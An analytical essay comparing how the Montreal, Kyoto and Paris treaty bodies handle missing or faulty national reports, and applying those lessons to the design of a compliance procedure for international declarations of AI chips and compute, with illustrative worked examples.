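The agency's proposals on raw materials, or feedstock, are more relevant. Countries reported producing 222,190 tonnes of CFCs in 2023, and 99.7 per cent of this was exempt feedstock. If producers diverted 6 per cent of that feedstock, the diverted amount would equal the whole rise in CFC-11 emissions found in 2018. The agency wants countries to report which products they make from feedstock, where and by what process. Reviewers could then compare a factory's purchases with its output, although a company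 might object that this would reveal commercial secrets.

The agency also wants more detail in the published data. The Secretariat publishes each country's consumption of 18 HFCs as a single figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A figure of 14,800 could represent one tonne of the most powerful gas or about 280 tonnes of the weakest. Atmospheric scientists measure each gas separately, so they cannot compare their results with a combined total. Publishing the separate figures would take little extra work, because countries already report most of these data by substance.

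Making more reports compulsory might achieve less. Countries are already legally required to report every two years on their research and public awareness work, but the Secretariat received five such reports, from three countries, in the ten years it reviewed. Ozone offices that ignore this requirement may also ignore new ones. Even if they complied, a requirement to report illegal production would reveal only what the authorities had found and were willing to disclose.

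Governments have resisted wider reform before. In 2002 some parties proposed strengthening the non-compliance procedure, but they withdrew the proposal because there was no consensus on the package. The parties had agreed in 1998 to review the procedure by the end of 2003, but they have not done so. The programme for their informal meeting on implementation in November 2025 covered licensing, illegal trade, data and assistance, but had no separate item on the non-compliance procedure. In July 2026 a Secretariat official told the Implementation Committee that the parties would probably look at the committee's meeting arrangements, a much narrower subject than the review the agency wants.

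Even with better monitoring, the committee would still depend on the government concerned. New stations could show sooner that a region was emitting too much, which might persuade that government to investigate. But finding the factory and learning why its output was missing from the report would require access to the site and its records, and the committee can gather information inside a country only if its government invites it.

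## What the records show about assistance and suspension

Kyoto barred states with defective reporting from emissions trading, while Montreal mostly offered them time, advice and money. The two approaches reflect different ideas about why states break treaties, which political scientists debated in the 1990s, after governments had agreed on Montreal's compliance procedure but before they agreed on Kyoto's.

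### Management and enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued for assistance in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They think states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate terms that suit them, officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to weigh the pros and cons each time, and most governments feel some obligation to keep a promise. When a state falls short, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take time. Punishment does little about any of these, so they recommend managing the problem through open reporting, technical help, ways to settle disputes about meaning, and persuasion. They think persuasion has some force because states need to remain members in good standing of the organisations they deal with.

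George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties but doubted that this showed enforcement to be unnecessary. Their argument depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs a larger penalty to deter cheating. If treaties without penalties have good compliance records, that may be because they required little of states.

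Suppose a proper report would cost a government 5 million euros to prepare, and the government values its good standing at 3 million, so it doesn't report. Either a grant of 3 million or a penalty of 3 million for not reporting would change its mind. Someone who saw only that the report had arrived could not tell whether the grant or the threat of a penalty had prompted it.

The theories give different advice about other governments. A government with no records or trained staff cannot produce a sound report quickly, however large the penalty. But if a government would gain 12 million by hiding some production and expects a one in five chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than 60 million would deter it, and a grant for better statistics would not.

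A reporting duty is easy to meet for a country that already keeps good energy statistics. It is harder for one that has to reconstruct decades of land-use records, as Romania and Ukraine did, and hardest for a government if accurate figures would show that it had broken its limit.

### What reinstatement times and reporting rates can show

The five states that Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended over their national systems all regained eligibility within 149 to 321 days. Under Montreal, nearly every report arrives eventually, although the parties have never suspended a country's trade for failing to report. Both approaches appear to have worked, but the procedures dealt with different states and different tasks.

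| | Kyoto's enforcement branch | Montreal's Implementation Committee |
|---|---|---|
| States concerned | Developed countries with emission targets | All 198 parties |
| What they report | Emissions and removals across the economy, with a national system behind them | Production and trade of named chemicals |
| Help available | Reviewers' advice, but no fund | Grants and technical staff for Article 5 parties |
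| What a state could lose | Access to carbon trading | Funding, status or trade rights, though rarely in practice |
| Who checks the figures | Expert review teams with access to the archive | The Secretariat, mostly by correspondence |

The best evidence for enforcement comes from Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine. Reviewers had recommended improvements to all three for years, but the main repairs came only when the enforcement branch was involved or about to be. Kyoto's procedure offered no money with these recommendations, however, so the cases don't show that well-funded assistance would have failed too.

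Bulgaria and Lithuania began repairs before they were suspended. Bulgaria sent its first work plan seven months before it lost eligibility, and Lithuania began to overhaul its system almost two years before. The prospect of a case may still have sped up the repairs, because Bulgaria wrote its plan soon after a critical review visit. Pressure from the European Union may also have contributed, since Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania were all members with reporting duties under EU law. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Ukraine was outside the EU and regained eligibility faster than any of them.

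Four of the five states were also formerly communist countries whose emissions had collapsed with their heavy industry after 1990. They could meet their limits easily, so they had little reason to hide emissions. Several could expect to have units to sell, so losing access to trading gave them a reason to fix their reports. Their cases therefore show little about how suspension would affect a government that was over its limit and wanted to conceal it.

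Kyoto's threat of suspension may have had its greatest effect on states that never became cases. These may include the states that, according to Greece, satisfied their reviewers with late improvements. Chayes and Chayes could attribute those improvements to expert advice, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could attribute them to the threat of a penalty. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the published reviews list a state's corrections but seldom give its reasons for making them.

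Montreal's reporting rate is high partly because the task is lighter. A country that imports a few refrigerants has far less to count than one that must estimate emissions from its farms, forests and factories. The Multilateral Fund also pays for many of the offices that do the counting. But lack of money can't easily explain Iceland, which is too rich to qualify for the Fund and still missed the cut-off two years in a row. Iceland's report cost little to produce and showed the country within its limits, so it had nothing obvious to gain by delay. The most likely reason seems to be inattention, with no serious consequence to correct it.

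Zahar points out that most Kyoto cases involved institutional faults that states soon fixed, so the cases look more like management problems than deliberate cheating. This is compatible with Victor's finding that cooperation works better when backed by pressure, because a penalty can make a government attend to a problem it did not intend to create.

States have also been more willing to report themselves under Montreal. Russia and four neighbours did so in 1995, and Israel did in 2025. By early 2012, no state had brought a case against itself under Kyoto. This fits the managerial theory, because a state that admitted a defective national system under Kyoto could expect suspension, whereas under Montreal it might get more time or a grant. But Kyoto's reviewers examined every state anyway, which left governments with less to disclose.

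### South Africa's letter to the facilitative branch

Kyoto's facilitative branch might have provided a clearer test of assistance, because it could not suspend anyone. It received its only formal case in 2006. Developed countries had to submit reports by 1 January of that year showing "demonstrable progress" towards their targets. Nearly six months later, South Africa wrote to the Compliance Committee about the states whose reports had not arrived. It wrote as chair of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc.

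The letter named 15 states: Austria, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Slovenia and Ukraine. It asked the branch to investigate the missing reports and consider whether they were signs of more serious problems, such as exceeded emission limits.

Latvia and Slovenia had submitted their reports by the time the branch met, so the branch decided not to proceed against them, with two abstentions and one vote against. It could not reach a decision on the other 13 states. A state could raise a question about another state, but members disagreed about whether South Africa had done so, because it had written on behalf of a group.

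The voting rule made deadlock likely, because any three of the ten members could block a decision to take up the case or to drop it. The branch missed its three-week deadline for a preliminary decision and had to report this to the full committee. Later in 2006, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted rules clarifying how to make such a submission, but the branch received no others.

The branch never considered why the reports were late, so the case is not evidence that assistance fails. Assistance also would not have been an obvious remedy for all 13 states. Bulgaria or Ukraine may have been short of staff, but Germany and France had the resources to write a progress report.

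South Africa's suspicion that late reports were a warning sign was reasonable but is hard to confirm. Bulgaria, Canada, Liechtenstein and Ukraine, which the letter had named, later came before the enforcement branch, but so did seven states it had not named. Canada was also on course to miss its emission limit by a wide margin.

The facilitative branch had little time to show its value. The Compliance Committee began work only in 2006, two years before the branch's mandate to give early warnings about inventories expired. The branch also depended on referrals from review teams, which sent it none, although Bulgaria could have benefited from detailed advice years before its suspension.

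### Missing reports under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states set their own climate targets in plans called nationally determined contributions. They report on emissions and progress every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Like Kyoto's committee, the agreement's 12-member Implementation and Compliance Committee includes specialists from different regions. It must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner" and cannot suspend or fine a state.

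The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and the latest climate plans were due on 10 February 2025. The table combines the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

| End of committee meeting | States missing at least one mandatory report | States without a new climate plan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 37 | 171 |
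| July 2025 | 33 | 163 |
| October 2025 | 28 | 130 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 55 |
| July 2026 | 14 | 45 |

Eleven more states missed the deadline but submitted their reports before the April 2025 meeting ended. This brings the total to 48 late states out of about 120 with a mandatory deadline, or 40 per cent. By July 2026, 14 of 119 states (12 per cent) had still not submitted a report. The missing reports are mostly from smaller emitters. By late October 2026, 137 parties had submitted a report, including some with no fixed deadline, and they accounted for about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

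The committee opened a case on every state in the April 2025 figures and asked each for an explanation. They cited late or insufficient funding, missing data, staff changes, slow procurement and long approval processes. Some states had no fully working inventory system, and others were dealing with armed conflict or political instability. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes would predict. But the states were explaining their own failures, and a government that had given the report low priority would be unlikely to say so.

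The committee could offer little help itself. It had no money to meet states in person, so it consulted four of them by video in autumn 2025 and invited representatives of bodies that provide finance and training. Some of the four said they had received support, and others said the support was not enough. The committee also commissioned a guide to the help available elsewhere. It told states that it could not change their deadlines.

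The falling numbers don't show how much the committee contributed. Eleven states reported late before it had opened any cases, so some of the later reports would probably have come without it. The largest drop, from 28 to 15, happened between October 2025 and March 2026. That period included the annual climate conference. It also included the date, a year after the deadline, from which the secretariat could schedule states that had not reported for a discussion of their progress with other governments.

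More than 45 states had given the committee no information by October 2025. In July 2026, 12 states still lacked a plan or report and had never replied. Members disagreed about whether to name them, and agreed to invite all 12 to the September meeting and decide then, depending on the response.

The committee later named only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays a report by Climate Home News. The other nine had replied or submitted something by the time the committee published its annual report. The prospect of publicity may have prompted them to respond, as embarrassment did several countries in the Montreal Protocol's early years, but they had also received another round of reminders and a personal invitation.

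By then, North Korea's trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons had been suspended under the Montreal Protocol, but neither the suspension nor the Paris committee's offers of help had produced a satisfactory reply. Both approaches depend on first getting a North Korean official to respond.

The Paris committee has even less experience handling wrong figures. It may consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a state's report only if that state consents. By July 2026 it had 43 final review reports to work from but was still discussing what counted as significant or persistent. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026 and will show whether the states that struggled with the first round have become more punctual.

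### Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto

A penalty works only on a state that stays in the treaty. Canada had agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose. A new government took office in 2006 and had made clear by 2007 that it did not intend to meet the target. The facilitative branch could have discussed this with Canada, but no review team or state referred the matter to it. The enforcement branch could not judge whether a state had met its emission limit until the commitment period was over.

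Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the commitment period ended. The timing suggests that Canada wanted to avoid a formal finding that it had broken its limit. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on units from other countries.

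It is less clear that the penalties made Canada withdraw. The main penalty was a deduction from a state's assigned amount for the next period, and Canada had already said it would not accept a target for that period, so there would have been nothing to deduct from. If Canada had stayed, it would still have faced a declaration of non-compliance, a demand for a plan and pressure to buy units.

Canada's government also objected that the treaty left out the United States, which had never joined, and set no binding limit for China. The government might have left for that reason even if Kyoto had had no enforcement branch. States do leave climate treaties that have no penalties, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020 and again in January 2026.

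Japan and Russia also refused targets for Kyoto's second period, but they didn't withdraw from the Protocol as Canada did. Russia was far below its first-period limit, and Japan was buying units to meet its own. Only Canada faced a large breach. This supports the view that the expected breach contributed to Canada's withdrawal, though it doesn't show how much was due to the cost of meeting the target and how much to fear of the consequences of missing it.

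Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could attribute Canada's withdrawal to a deep commitment backed by too weak a penalty. Chayes and Chayes could answer that a larger penalty would only have given Canada more reason to leave. Both readings concern the emission limit rather than reporting. Canada had fixed its registry in 2008 and kept its eligibility, and none of the six states that the enforcement branch suspended between 2008 and 2011 left the treaty. After withdrawing, Canada continued to submit the yearly inventory that the Convention required.

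### Causes that the records cannot separate

None of these procedures isolates the effect of assistance. Kyoto had penalties and advice but no fund. Montreal's Fund could help a country and also withhold the next payment, so countries that received grants risked losing further funding. When Mauritania sent its data under threat of losing its status, or Armenia accepted an inspection that the Fund would pay for, help and pressure came from the same source. The Paris committee has no penalties, but it also has very little money, so its slow progress with some states provides little evidence of what generous assistance could achieve.

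Inability and unwillingness are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Kyoto's inspectors could establish whether a system worked, and the Paris committee can record the reasons a state gives, but neither can see how a finance ministry chose its priorities.

Reporting rates also count reports whether or not the figures in them are true. A grant might raise the rate by paying for a survey that produces better numbers or for a consultant who just fills in the form, and a threat of suspension might lead officials to search their archives or to invent plausible figures before the deadline. The atmospheric evidence on CFC-11 shows that nearly complete reporting under a treaty can still miss a large amount of production.

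The Montreal Protocol may soon provide a slightly better comparison, because the Multilateral Fund's budget will shrink in 2027 while the list of possible sanctions stays the same. If reporting gets worse in the countries that rely on the Fund but not in richer ones, that would be evidence that assistance had been helping. It would not be conclusive, because those countries would have lost some of their reason to please the Fund as well as some of their staff.

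## Which procedure fits which error in an AI compute declaration

At the end of 2026, no treaty requires states to declare their AI chips or data centres to one another. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. These include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and chip registries.

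The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither has enforcement or verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operating by mid-November. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough. They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but keeping that promise doesn't require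 anyone to count chips.

### Reporting rules for companies

Some governments already collect compute figures from companies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate that number. A company may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, but it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. One method uses this formula:

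training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation

In one example, the European Commission (2025) calculates that 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, amount to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming 50 per cent utilisation. If the true utilisation was 40 per cent, the result would be a fifth lower, so one doubtful assumption can use up most of the margin. A company could also report 0.8 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which would put the true figure over the threshold even though the error was within the margin.

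The margin suits a quantity that companies have to calculate, sometimes before training is finished. It would be generous for a count of chips, which an inspector can check by walking along the racks.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading chip export controls by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

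The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says the exporter must report. Katten, another law firm, says in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the recipient must report every month. If specialist lawyers can differ about who files a report, data centre operators could easily get it wrong too.

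Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The count will include only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so it would not cover all the AI chips in the country. The government expects to put a bill before parliament in 2027.

### What the verification papers cover

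*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification that can begin with a declaration. A state reports its chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and cameras or devices on the chips then show whether any have left. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records how its chips were used to show that too few chip-hours remain for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm the use of 6.9 million, only 300,000 could have gone to something else.

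In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite imagery and intelligence, with access that the inspected state grants. Verifying rules about what data centres compute is harder than counting chips, and they judge that states could not yet do it but could after five years of serious effort.

According to Ansari, cloud companies' billing records are usable now but don't cover chips that a company runs on its own premises. Meters built into chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more years to become widespread. He recommends equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's does, rather than tamper-proof equipment.

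The reports by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues are mainly about catching a state that cheats. Scher and Thiergart assume a sophisticated government adversary and do not cover enforcement. Neither report has a chapter on correcting honest mistakes or settling a disputed count. If inspectors find 12,000 chips where a state declared 10,000, somebody still has to decide whether the difference is a breach, a clerical error or a disagreement about what counts as a chip.

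### Likely errors, with examples

The numbers below are invented, and the declarations give the stock on 31 December in units of a reference chip.

Several companies may have a claim to the same chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore-based company, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre belonging to YTL. Malaysia could count such chips because they are on its territory, Singapore because of the parent company, and China because of the user. If all three countries declared the same 20,000 chips, their declarations would add up to 60,000. Within one country that has 400,000 chips, the declared total would be 420,000 if an owner and a renter both reported the same 20,000, and 380,000 if each left the reporting to the other.

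States also need a way to add up different chip types. The US rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips, at 16,000 TPP per chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). When the European Commission measures training compute, it counts every operation equally, however long the numbers are. A chip that works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers therefore has the same TPP in both modes but performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit mode. If a state has 50,000 newer chips, and each counts as 2 reference chips under one method and 2.5 under another, the state could correctly declare either 100,000 or 125,000 reference chips.

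Some chips are installed but have no electricity. Malaysia's trade minister has spoken of data centres that book 100 megawatts and use only 50, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A site with 60,000 chips and power for 40,000 could declare either number. Outside analysts who estimate the number of chips from electricity use have a related problem. Fifty megawatts would supply 50,000 chips if each chip and its cooling need 1 kilowatt, but only about 33,000 if they need 1.5 kilowatts. The technology site Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone.

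If 10,000 chips leave one country on 28 December and reach another on 9 January, they may appear in neither country's declaration or in both. Another 15,000 old chips in a warehouse might be scrap, or a reserve that a company could reinstall in a week. The Malaysian minister also said that some companies had imported chips and later re-exported them, so a total based only on imports would be too high.

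A mistake in the first declaration could last for years. Suppose a treaty allows each state's stock to grow by 20 per cent from its opening level. A state with 270,000 chips that declares 300,000 gets a limit of 360,000 instead of 324,000, so it can add 36,000 more chips than it should.

A late report may be accurate and still mislead. If a state's stock doubles every year, it will grow from 400,000 chips at the end of December to about 504,000 by the end of April.

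Some agencies don't have the data. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that operators had not yet given it details of their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper The Star that operators had never had to disclose this and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips in their buildings. Suppose 35 of a country's 50 operators answer a survey and report 280,000 chips, an average of 8,000 each. The national total is 400,000 if the other 15 have the same average, 340,000 if they average 4,000, and 490,000 if they average 14,000.

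Finally, a government may leave out 80,000 chips on purpose, or a company may hide them from the government. As with China's unreported CFC-11, the size of the gap would not show which had happened.

### Matching the errors to the treaties' tools

The table suggests a response to each error. The last column separates published proposals for AI from inferences based on the treaty cases.

| Error | Suitable response | Basis |
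|---|---|---|
| Chips counted twice or by nobody | Query, then a correction supported by contracts and serial numbers | Inference from Zambia's double-counted refrigerants |
| Different conversions | One conversion table for all states, with a hearing if its meaning is disputed | Inference from Croatia's case |
| Unpowered, retired or in-transit chips | Query and correction, with visits to storage sites | Inspections published by Scher and Thiergart; the rest inferred from Montreal |
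| Wrong opening stock | Purchase and customs papers before anyone changes the limit | Inference from Montreal's baseline rules |
| Late report | Short grace period, then a provisional figure that errs against the state | Inference from Kyoto's deadlines and adjustments |
| Agency without data | Technical help, and a deadline for making companies report | Inference from Bulgaria and Armenia |
| Refusal or concealment | Inspection, hearing, then suspension of a benefit | Inspections published by Scher and Thiergart; the rest inferred from Kyoto |

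A compute secretariat should query more than just the states that seem to have too many chips. Otherwise its queries would mostly catch overstated numbers, as Montreal's do. It could pick some declarations at random and ask for the same documents whatever the declared total.

A dispute over conversions, like Croatia's over its base year, needs a ruling on what the treaty means and should not lead to suspension. Declarations that listed each chip model separately would avoid much of this kind of dispute, because anyone could recalculate the total with a different conversion table. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants separate figures for each HFC for a similar reason.

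The evidence needed to correct an opening stock should depend on the direction of the correction. A higher figure would raise the state's limit, so the state should have to produce invoices and shipping papers. If the state wants a lower figure, which would tighten its own limit, a compute treaty could accept less evidence than Montreal's committee wanted from the Cook Islands.

The provisional figure should err against the state, as Kyoto's adjustments did, so it would be high for the current stock and low for the opening stock.

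An agency that has no data may need a disclosure law more than a grant. Malaysia's ministry can't report customer details that operators have never had to disclose, so the first remedy is to require disclosure by law. Royce Tan recommends a secure and confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets. He is writing about Malaysia's own rules, but an agency preparing a treaty declaration would need something similar.

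The new US rule offers a small precedent for handling missing information. If a data centre will not give a supplier information about its customers, the supplier counts as knowing that the use is prohibited, according to Katten. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a red flag arises when a data centre "cannot or will not" provide enough information, and the exporter must resolve it before going ahead. An exporter can treat inability and refusal alike because it can decline the sale in either case. A treaty body would have to tell them apart, since it should respond to inability with help and to refusal with pressure.

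### A declaration of 400,000 chips

Suppose a state declares 400,000 reference chips. Outside analysts estimate from sales records, satellite images and electricity data that the true stock is between 430,000 and 520,000.

That range runs from 7.5 to 30 per cent above the declaration. If a treaty used Kyoto's single-year test, which failed an inventory when adjustments added more than 7 per cent, the state would fail even on the lowest estimate, whereas under the EU's margin for training compute it would pass even on the highest. Copying a tolerance from another field could therefore decide the case before anyone had examined the evidence.

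The secretariat could calculate a provisional figure by Kyoto's method. The middle of the range is 475,000 chips. If the range has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true number, the uncertainty is 45,000 either way, or 9.5 per cent. Kyoto's multiplier for uncertainty of up to 10 per cent was 1.02, which gives 484,500 chips. Before using that figure, the secretariat would send the state the calculation and give it six weeks to reply, as Kyoto's reviewers did.

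**An innocent explanation.** The state replies that it left out 38,000 chips because they had no power yet, and that an old conversion table made the total 9,000 too low. Another 14,000 chips were at sea on 31 December. If the treaty counts every chip on a state's territory, powered or not, the corrected declaration is 447,000, which excludes the chips at sea. The analysts had probably included those because they appear in sales records, so the comparable total is 461,000, which is inside the range.

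Even with a good fit, the true number could still be near 520,000. Inspectors could visit the warehouse where the 38,000 chips are supposed to be. With eight chips to a server, there should be 4,750 servers. If a tenth of them did not exist, a random check of 30 entries on the list would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing server (1 − 0.9^30). The analysts should also recalculate their range with the new information, and the secretariat should ask whether earlier declarations contained the same mistake.

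If the explanation holds, the other states would record the correction and close the case. The error was 47,000 chips, almost 12 per cent of the original declaration, so a penalty based only on the error's size would punish an honest government that answered on time.

**A weak reporting office.** The state replies that it can't explain the gap. Its total came from the survey described above, which 15 of 50 operators did not answer, and the agency has no legal power to make them answer. The provisional figure of 484,500 would now replace the declared total. Independent experts would compare customs papers, sellers' records and operators' accounts, as the Multilateral Fund's experts do for refrigerants. Meanwhile, the government would prepare a law to make reporting compulsory.

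Suppose the state's limit is 470,000 and the experts eventually count 455,000. The provisional figure would have wrongly put the state over its limit. Such a figure is too uncertain to support a finding that the state broke its limit, but it can justify postponing new chip imports until the count is finished, and the delay gives the government a reason to cooperate. The count would also need a firm deadline, perhaps six months. Armenia's baseline will stay in dispute for at least three years, and a stock that doubled annually would grow eightfold in three years.

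Outsiders can check whether the government answers letters, admits the experts and orders companies to reply, even though they will not be able to see whether it is really trying. If it does none of these things after receiving help, its case should move to the stricter procedure.

**A refusal to answer.** The state ignores the query, or says that its chips are a matter of national security. The security claim could be sincere, so the secretariat should first offer a less intrusive check. Inspectors from countries that the state accepts could count chips in selected buildings and report only the totals.

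If the state rejects every form of access, the provisional figure could rise to 520,000 chips, the top of the range, because the state could have ruled that number out and chose not to. A hearing would follow, on a timetable similar to Kyoto's expedited one of about 14 weeks. The finding should be that the state broke its duty to answer, not that it hid 120,000 chips, since it may have refused access to protect the location of a military site or the name of a customer.

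Suspension would come next, if the treaty provides a benefit to suspend. The state should get the benefit back after an inspection, as states did under Kyoto. A government that has just refused to explain its numbers should not be able to end a suspension by sending new ones, the way North Korea can under Montreal.

### Where the comparison with Kyoto and Montreal is weak

Most cases under the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols could be judged by committee members who had no direct interest in them. An AI agreement may have only a few parties that matter, and the United States and China would each sometimes be the suspect, sometimes the accuser and sometimes a judge. Other members might not look neutral either. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and VOA quotes China's objection to closed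 and exclusive groupings. If those ten sat on a committee with China, their votes alone could form a three-quarters majority against it. Requiring both rivals to agree would let either one block a case against itself. Technical inspectors might have to do the counting, with governments deciding only what follows from it.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle for chips than for refrigerants or cattle. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and say that the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. Partial solutions include devices that would reveal only a chip's general location, which Scher and Thiergart describe, and confidential invoices, which Montreal's committee already accepts. The evidence against a state may also be secret. Kyoto's enforcement branch had to tell a state what information a question was based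 on, but a government that estimated a rival's stock from spies or intercepted messages might refuse to reveal how it did so. The accused state then could not explain the gap between that estimate and its declaration. A fair rule would admit only evidence that the state can see and answer, even though this would exclude some true evidence.

The treaties' yearly cycles are also slow. Kyoto's review could take 47 weeks from the day an inventory was due. A stock of 400,000 chips that doubled every year would reach almost 750,000 in that time, and would grow by a fifth even in the 14 weeks of the expedited procedure. The yearly doubling is an assumption, but Ansari notes that the computing power used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. States could report quarterly or monthly instead, since a chip register is easier to update than an estimate of emissions from farms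 and forests.

Errors in a compute declaration would matter for longer than errors in an emissions inventory, however, because chips are a stock and emissions are a flow. A factory missing from one year's inventory affects that year's total, but 50,000 chips missing from the first declaration will be missing from every later one until someone finds them or they wear out. Dropping an old case just because the total has since doubled would therefore be a mistake.

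In one respect, chips are easier to trace than gases. Atmospheric scientists could detect CFC-11 but had trouble working out where it came from. A chip maker knows how many advanced chips it has sold and to whom, at least until the first buyer sells them on. This advantage may not last. Ansari thinks the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough for such controls is getting shorter.

The hardest thing to replace is a benefit that the treaty can take away. Access to advanced chips is the most obvious candidate, and losing it would seriously hurt countries that import them. Malaysia and Indonesia already need US licences. The Commerce Department has also said that it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or by adding names to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. But one government makes these decisions, and it also competes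 with the buyers. The United States would lose little from a suspension of imports that its own companies control, and China would lose less than a country with full access because it already faces export controls. If either country broke the agreement, the practical penalty might be that the other stops observing its own limits, which would end the agreement.

There is no Multilateral Fund for compute either. One might not need to be large, since an agency would have to register chips rather than replace a country's refrigerators. Wealthier states could supply software, training and visiting experts. Harack and colleagues also discuss agreements in which one state provides chips to another, and a treaty could make those deliveries conditional on sound reporting. Harack and colleagues expect the supplier's worries about misuse to remain the main limit on such agreements.

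### Facilitative, enforcement or staged

The three designs below are inferences from the Kyoto and Montreal cases, not published proposals for compute.

A facilitative procedure would work like the Montreal Protocol's committee, through queries, plans and help. The case for it is strongest in the early years, because no state has practice in making these declarations and the first round will probably contain as many mistakes as the first HFC baselines did. Governments that expect help are also more likely to report their own errors, as Russia and Israel did under Montreal.

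However, a government that is hiding chips can cooperate very slowly. It can ask for an expert, dispute the method and promise documents for the next meeting while its stock keeps growing. One answer is to remove the benefit of delay by using a high provisional figure and postponing imports until the question is settled. That would help with states that depend on imports, but it would also make the procedure less purely facilitative, since a state would face these measures before anyone had found it at fault.

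One argument for an enforcement procedure is that a state might gain a lot by cheating. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that deeper agreements need larger penalties, and a limit on chips would be deep if governments thought their security depended on AI. Fixed consequences would also leave less room for favouritism among rivals. The states suspended under Kyoto did repair their national systems, usually within a year.

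But those states mostly had weak offices and little reason to hide emissions. Automatic suspension would punish the state where 15 operators failed to report as heavily as one with a secret data centre. A wrong estimate by outsiders could also trigger it, and a powerful state that felt falsely accused might leave. To limit these risks, automatic consequences should apply only to things a government controls, such as missing a deadline, ignoring a query or turning inspectors away. A gap between two estimates would then start an inquiry but could not lead to suspension by itself. This would protect honest states fairly well, but it does not settle what to suspend when a state makes its own chips.

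A staged procedure would start with a query, then move to a provisional figure, help or inspection, a hearing and finally suspension. It suits the constructed case because all three versions of that case look the same on the first day, and only the state's later conduct distinguishes them. By then, the procedure will have produced evidence of that conduct.

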